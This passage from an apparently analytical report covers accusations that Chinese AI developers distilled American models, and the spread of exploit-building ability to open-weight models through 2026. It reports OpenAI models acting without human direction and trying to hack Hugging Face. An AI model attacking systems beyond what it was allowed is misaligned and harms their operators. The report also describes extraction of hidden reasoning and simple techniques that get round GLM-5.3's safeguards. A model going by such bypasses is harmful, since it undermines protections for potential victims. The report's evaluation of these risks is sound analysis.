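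Anthropic published much larger figures the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax as the other companies accused.

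Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the answers for training. It says this exposed private data, including live credentials for a Russian government database. Alibaba trained on Claude's answers and also used Claude to help build its training systems.

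At the end of September, OpenAI described a campaign that began in the first week of July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the company says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it did not offer hard evidence for the link.

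The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes work by eight researchers from seven institutions, all outside the accusing companies. The work suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from leading American models, and it also implicated Z.ai. These findings make the accusations more credible, though the researchers are less certain than American officials.

### Dates that don't fit

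The three agencies said that DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though they came out in August and September 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original version.

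The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released several successors to V3 under similar names, including V3.2 at the end of that year. Answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into V3.2. But the agencies say the distillation took place by mid-2025, before either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available, so either the period or the list of models must be wrong.

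For the original R1, the list leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly one or two smaller OpenAI models with unclear names. None of these models produced long reasoning traces of the kind that made R1 famous. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, which R1 was said to have copied. The advisory therefore gives no good reason to doubt DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned to reason, although DeepSeek may still have used American models for other parts of its training.

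The claims about Moonshot are more consistent with the models' release dates. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 using GPT-4o and Kimi K3 using Claude Fable 5, and each American model came out before the Kimi model. However, the agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose answers could be used without a fraudulent account. The agencies seem to have combined authorized and unauthorized distillation in one list.

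These mistakes make the advisory weak support for any claim about a particular model. The House report of November has the same weakness because its investigators drew on the advisory. The campaigns may still have happened, since the agencies may have had good intelligence and summarized it carelessly.

### How much text the exchanges contained

Anthropic's count of exchanges does not show how much text a developer obtained to learn from, because a single exchange could contain a short answer or a long programming session. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That average is very long for a conversation but possible for programming, where the model often reads whole files before it replies. The three agencies wrote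 of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests a much shorter average.

The table shows the totals if an exchange contains 1,000 tokens or 10,000. The number of exchanges is Anthropic's minimum for each company.

| Company and report | Exchanges | Total at 1,000 tokens each | Total at 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion |
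| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 12.1 billion | 121 billion |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion |

Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 base models on 18 trillion tokens. All the exchanges in the February report would come to about 0.9% of that total at 10,000 tokens each, or about 0.09% at 1,000 tokens each, so the Chinese companies could not have built their base models mainly from these exchanges. Even Alibaba's much larger collection would make up only about 8% of a training set that size at 10,000 tokens per exchange, and less than 1% at 1,000.

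Later training uses far less text. The 16 million exchanges are 20 times as many as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, although not every exchange would make a useful example. A set of that size is more than enough to teach a good base model new skills.

CNAS makes a similar comparison but overstates the result. It cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that R1's own set of worked examples contained 6.4 billion tokens, then says that the text extracted from Claude, even divided among the three companies, would be larger "by orders of magnitude". An equal third of Lambert's estimate would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set, or about one order of magnitude larger. The companies also did not take equal shares. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long as Lambert estimates, they would total between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens,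 less than R1's set.

The count could overstate or understate the amount of distillation. Some exchanges came from customers whose requests Moonshot or DeepSeek had forwarded, and the companies may not have trained on all of them. But Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, and it says that Chinese developers also buy saved conversations from resellers, which would not show up as new requests. When a developer asks Claude to grade attempts by the developer's own model, a reply of only a few words may still be valuable.

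### Main reason or one factor among several

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party took a position close to the administration's. In their November report, the committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In the foreword, the chairmen wrote that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

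CNAS, which also wants strong action against distillation, explains why nobody has measured distillation's effect. The direct method would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American models' test scores doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming is easier to distill or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers will pay for.

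CNAS reasons that companies in a very competitive market presumably found American models' answers useful, since they went to considerable trouble and expense to collect them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how useful the answers were. A company would also pay for distillation if it saved a few months of work or replaced expensive human-written examples. CNAS adds that China has fewer specialist companies that supply training tasks and expert-written data, which would make American models' answers more valuable to Chinese developers. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

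Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation considerably improved models at programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that copying general reasoning could help a model with dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. This agrees with R1's effect on the models distilled from it, but Anthropic has an interest in the result, and its report gives no details of the experiments.

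Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation in China had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model and making 10,750 training examples for a large Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese.

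Because these researchers published their methods, their papers are better evidence that the practice is common than anonymous briefings are. The papers don't show how much it contributed to the best commercial models. Reuters also found that the Chinese government, in its documents, encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but does not tell companies to distill American models.

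In July, Sokhansanj made the best case for doubting that distillation was the main cause of Chinese developers' success. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet it was among China's strongest developers. The September figures weaken this argument, because DeepSeek had by then collected 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. But that campaign can't account for the models DeepSeek had released before it.

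On this evidence, it is safer to call distillation "one factor among several". The February exchanges were too few to supply the broad knowledge in a base model, and R1-Zero showed that a Chinese developer could produce advanced reasoning by itself. But distillation may well have been a major factor in how quickly Chinese companies matched new American skills, especially in programming and long tasks, where the campaigns concentrated. MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that the answers made a meaningful difference.

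American officials have another reason to worry about even a modest contribution from distillation. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired a skill from a closed American model, others can distill it from that developer's model, often with permission. Those others don't have to get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's defenses.

### What the law forbids

American politicians often call unauthorized distillation theft. The case for that under American law is weaker than it sounds and depends on what the copier took and how it got access. Sokhansanj examines the possibilities.

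Copyright protects works with a human author, which a model's answers usually don't have. It also protects the developer's software, but distillation doesn't copy it. Patents offer no better protection, because a student model can learn from a teacher's answers without using any patented method.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's weights qualify, but a distiller never obtains them. A distiller collects the model's answers, and ordinary answers don't qualify because the company shows them to anyone with an account. A court might still object to collecting them on a huge scale. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anybody could look up one at a time, but that case involved a private database and alleged copying of software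 code.

Hidden reasoning traces strengthen the trade secret argument. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI reported campaigns to extract such reasoning, and Anthropic said some attempts had succeeded. The companies withhold this text, so they can more easily argue that they tried to keep it secret. The argument remains largely untested. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit over tricking a model into revealing information, but the parties settled before the court reached the question.

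Distillers often break a contract. OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models without permission. A company can sue a customer who breaks these terms or close the customer's account. But breaking a website's terms is not usually a crime. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover somebody who has legitimate access and uses it for a forbidden purpose.

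Prosecutors have a better case when the copier lied to get access. Anthropic says resellers used false identities and stolen payment cards and access keys. Sokhansanj thinks evading a ban through false accounts or misrepresented credentials could violate the hacking law, and CNAS adds that it may be wire fraud. These offenses do not depend on what the copier later did with the model's answers.

Winning such a case is still difficult when the people responsible are abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Resellers can also close and reopen under another name.

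### The charge of double standards

China's Ministry of Commerce says the United States condemns Chinese companies for doing what American companies also do. It has said many American developers have used Chinese models for distillation. At a trial in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The three agencies nevertheless list xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek copied, and do not accuse any American company.

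The comparison with American use of Chinese models is weak. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that expressly allows others to distill it, so developers who do so need no false accounts and break no agreement. Musk's testimony is more awkward for the American side, because OpenAI's terms restrict distillation. xAI's case may differ in scale and deception, since nobody has accused it of running thousands of accounts under false names. But if distilling a competitor's model is theft in itself, as some politicians say, then xAI also committed theft.

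A broader version of the complaint is that American companies trained their own models on a great deal of text collected from people who had not agreed to this. Some of those people have sued. Sokhansanj argues that developers who learned from everybody else's work should not get a new right to stop others from learning from theirs. He wants the law to focus on fraudulent access, which would leave ordinary distillation legal for universities, small companies and developers of open-weight models.

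### The bill and the threat of sanctions

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill concerns closed models owned by Americans. The Secretary of State would assess which foreign organizations were extracting the models' capabilities, and the government would publish a list of offenders.

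According to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, the companies responsible could then face two penalties. The Commerce Department could put them on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending them controlled American goods and technology. The government could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

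The bill had still not become law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it and the government to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List for distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned in July of more sanctions, and the House committees recommended in November that the government impose costs on illicit extraction. In October, members of both parties had proposed a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance for companies on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

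The Entity List might not achieve much because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not currently treat a model's answers, or cloud computing in general, as goods that need a licence. A listed company could therefore still buy those answers legally. Anthropic says Z.ai, which is already on the list, ran a campaign against Claude in June using 273 fraudulent accounts. CNAS recommends that the president use emergency powers to forbid American companies to serve the developers responsible, and impose blocking sanctions if those developers continue.

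Blocking sanctions would do more harm, especially to a company like Alibaba with a large international business. But Sokhansanj expects them to work better as punishment or a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation. The sanctions would not remove anything the Chinese models had already learned.

### Delays in November

The first reports that American measures were slowing Chinese developers came on 26 November from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. They attributed the slowdown to defenses against distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic had been strengthening for months, and to a new American rule on overseas computing that had taken effect only on 19 November.

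Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but missed that target. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one source says that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work too.

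*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had begun to use Google's and Meta's latest models, which the source considered attractive substitutes. If so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses had worked well enough to make Moonshot look elsewhere, but not to make it give up distillation. A developer's protection then depends partly on how well its competitors defend models of similar quality.

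The new rule requires data centers to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power, which 陳 puts at about the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing operators have 90 days to apply. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centers to rent advanced American chips that they could not import.

The sources make more dramatic claims about the rule than about distillation, but their claims about the rule are predictions. One source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which depends heavily on rented computing, expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas access, which would put Kimi K4 at around the middle of 2027. It may not lose everything, because it has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to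 approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun to operate its own data center with Chinese chips.

The rule was only a week old, so it can hardly explain most of the delay Z.ai had already suffered. The safeguards are a better explanation, but the source called them only part of the cause, and a model four times as large as its predecessor could easily run late for ordinary technical reasons. Companies that have missed a deadline may also prefer to blame the US government. The reports are still some of the best evidence that distillation mattered to these developers, because they come from people familiar with the Chinese companies rather than from American competitors.

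## How the ability to build exploits spread, April to December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic had the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and the company decided who could use it. Within five months, anybody could download a Chinese model that did almost as well in Anthropic's tests.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company withheld it from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access for defensive work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI was improving so quickly that Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability eventually,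 and it wanted trusted defenders to have it before malicious actors did. Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks, at least on some tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in 3 of 10, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still refuse requests and close accounts.

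Anthropic's model was improving too. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

The two versions caused some confusion about how far ahead Anthropic was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people who thought GPT-5.5 was about as good had seen results for the earlier version, which GPT-5.5 did roughly match. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Harder tests showed that the later version was much better at developing exploits.

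In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards meant to keep it from helping attackers. Baptista and Chen describe its counterpart, Mythos 5, as the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organizations.

### How far behind open-weight models were in July

Defenders permanently lose their head start when an open-weight model reaches the same level. In July, AISI published its first estimate of how long that takes. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well at release.

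The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 as requiring one to three years of experience, 19 as requiring three to ten years, and 8 as requiring more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

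The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that begins after the attacker has got in. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even when it was released.

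AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months from GLM-5.2's results, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the results from short tasks more than those from simulated networks, because it had only a few networks. A model that stalls in a long attack may also have lost track of its plan rather than reached a step it couldn't perform.

The open-weight models were cheaper as well as newer. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the same comparison between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with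 an open-weight model, although extra attempts don't help much if the model always stalls at the same step.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, from February, in cyber ability, and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. By that measure, it was four months behind the frontier in cyber and six months behind overall. Some press reports had put it closer. In June, Axios wrote in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its ability to carry out tasks by itself. Neither CAISI's results nor AISI's support this for cyberattacks.

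The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

### Kimi K3 could not finish an exploit

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. In the meantime, the two government institutes tested it together on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches toward a complete exploit. It may first make the browser crash, then read and change parts of memory that should be off limits, then redirect the program. At the last stage it runs code of its choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target.

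K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It earned all of its credit in the earlier stages and completed none of the 41 exploits, while the leading American models completed 20 on average.

K3 did somewhat better on the simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had done this before, the best of them in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it access and directed it to. Real networks may be harder, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests but left K3's on, and K3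 still attempted the attacks.

The 41 flaws are already public, so an up-to-date browser should resist any exploit from this test. But an attacker could give the same model a newer flaw.

### Did safeguards keep the skill from spreading?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other work. American officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. If it did, K3 would have learned a lot about programming and general knowledge from Claude's answers but little about building exploits, because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests.

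*GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's model card, includes results that can be used to check this pattern across several models. The table shows percentage scores on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests programming and other command-line work; CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws; and ExploitBench. The ExploitBench score in the Fable 5 row is for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without safeguards.

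| Model | Terminal Bench 2.1 | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | 78.1 | 40.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 83.6 | 76.5 |

K3 equaled Fable 5 on the first test and came close on the second, but scored less than half as much as Mythos 5 on the third. This is what we would expect if The Decoder's explanation were right. However, Claude Opus 4.8 shows much the same pattern, and Anthropic could train it on as many of its own models' exploits as it liked. Anthropic may have chosen not to, but a model can evidently be good at programming and much weaker at exploits for reasons unrelated to blocked distillation. The first two tests may also make the models look more alike than they are, since all of them scored between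 77% and 89%.

CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are also evidence against the explanation that safeguards held back Chinese developers' progress in cyber. If they had, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in cyber than in general ability, but it was closer. The cyber comparison covers more than exploit building, so it only weakens the explanation. A harder test came in August, when another Chinese developer greatly improved its model's exploit building in two months.

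### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card attributes every improvement to post-training, the training that follows a model's original training on text. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.2 had built 39 working exploits with six hours per task. GLM-5.3 built 130, and Mythos 5 built 247.

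Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the model's ability to build exploits "emergent" on the model card and says it developed faster than expected as the company increased post-training. Both accounts could be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them.

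Exploit building suits this kind of training because a program can check the result, such as whether an exploit meant to read a secret file retrieved its contents. The developer can reward the attempts that work, as DeepSeek did with correct answers to mathematics problems. The model can then improve without examples from a better model, so a closed model's safeguards cannot prevent it.

In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

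Z.ai recognized the danger and held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model, strengthened its safeguards and let selected security partners use it. It then released the weights under a licence with very few conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organizations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

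GLM-5.3's model card recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. One user can download a model many times, so probably far fewer people have it. Its 753 billion weights take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, so running the full model requires a powerful server.

On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own comparison on 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). With that many attempts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.5 points. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude's.

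Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but tests by the Japanese and American governments support its finding that GLM-5.3 is good at exploits. GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. In October the security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better.

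### Where the skill came from

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the base model it already had, so GLM-5.3 cannot be a copy of Mythos Preview's weights. Z.ai's own training therefore produced much of the model's ability to build exploits, but perhaps not all of it.

Z.ai's statement that every gain came from post-training does not rule out distillation, since that is the stage at which developers normally use another model's answers. Anthropic says Z.ai ran a distillation campaign against Claude in June, two months before the announcement of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that even answers showing only general reasoning may have helped. Safeguards that block only questions about exploits would let such answers through.

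News of Mythos Preview may also have encouraged other developers to follow, as Cottier thought the publicity about GPT-3 had. But GPT-5.5 came so soon after Mythos Preview that OpenAI can hardly have developed it in response. It seems more likely that several developers were improving their models at programming and long tasks, and that the ability to build exploits came with those improvements.

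Only Z.ai could separate these causes, by repeating the training with each one removed in turn, and it has little reason to. The Decoder may have been right about what K3 lacked and where Moonshot had failed to get it, but any protection this gave seems to have been brief, because another company announced a much better exploit builder within a month of K3's release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model also used its predecessor's base model and improved mostly through post-training, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

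This time Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier adds that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. The reduction is meant to leave less skill for a user to unlock, whereas a safeguard that refuses requests leaves the skill in the model.

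The model was still very good at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the three, a small company's network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods disabled. Both models had the same software tools and no internet connection. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards. It used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42.

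Moonshot's precaution may have worked and still made little difference to AISI's comparison. An attacker can get through a network using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, without writing new exploits, and skill at administering computers includes a lot of knowledge about both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well K3.1 Pro builds exploits. If Moonshot did reduce that skill, somebody with the weights could try to restore it through further training, much as Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score without changing the base model. However, few groups could afford to train a model with around 3 trillion weights.

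### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI also estimates the lag, using an index that combines many cybersecurity tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The table compares this estimate with the others.

| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
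|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) | 4 to 5 months |
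| Barry, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 (August) | Best models of January or February | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 months |

Anthropic found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly equaled a model from April, but Epoch's index puts it at the level of closed models from before April. The estimates probably differ because GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at building exploits, the only skill Anthropic's figure covers, while the index also counts skills at which it is weaker. A defender can therefore learn little about a particular kind of attack from a single "cyber lag" figure.

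The lag also depends on which dates are used. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October but published the weights in November, and using the later date adds a week or two. Developers have closed models internally before they announce them, so an open-weight model may be further behind the best model in existence than these figures suggest.

CAISI also measures the gap in ability between American and Chinese models, on a scale where a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the stronger model has an even chance, the weaker one has odds of 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. Chinese models have improved on this scale since early 2025 but have stayed behind American ones.

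AISI concluded in December that the lag between closed and open-weight models had "broadly held" since July. In the same period, the attacks that anyone could carry out with a downloaded model became much more advanced, because open-weight models were going through the same jump in capability that closed models had made in April. When the lag is steady, defenders have the same number of months to prepare each time, but they have to prepare for a more capable attacker.

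### Defenders' gains and reported misuse

Defenders can download the same models. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The flaws were in operating systems, browsers and networking software, and some were about 40 years old. Patching them could protect a great many people.

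In July, OpenAI models acting without human direction tried to hack into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face repelled the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

But attackers can use the models too. In April, Chmura predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe fears that criminals with a private model could run teams of hacking agents that break into one network after another while their operators do something else.

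There is little public evidence yet that this has happened with GLM-5.3. Blanco reports Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as saying that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The absence of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to detect, investigate and publicly report an attack.

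Investigators may also fail to recognize the model's part in an attack. Anthropic has been able to describe several campaigns in which attackers used Claude, because their requests passed through its servers. Z.ai has no records of requests to private copies of GLM-5.3, so investigators have only what the attacker leaves on the victim's computers.

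## What spread does to limits and declarations, 2025 and 2026

Arms control treaties usually set a numerical limit and have each party declare what it holds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships each navy had to scrap. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union could each deploy at most 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI, and the United States and the European Union have written numerical thresholds into their rules.

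A limit of this sort assumes that the parties can count what they are limiting and know who has it, and that it stays gone once a party gives it up. Exploits and AI models both violate these assumptions, but in nearly opposite ways.

### What inspectors can count

If a state declares 60 exploits, its rivals can check the number only by examining them, and anyone who examines an exploit can have the flaw it uses patched. The state would lose every exploit it declared but could keep any it hid, although the reduction would at least be permanent.

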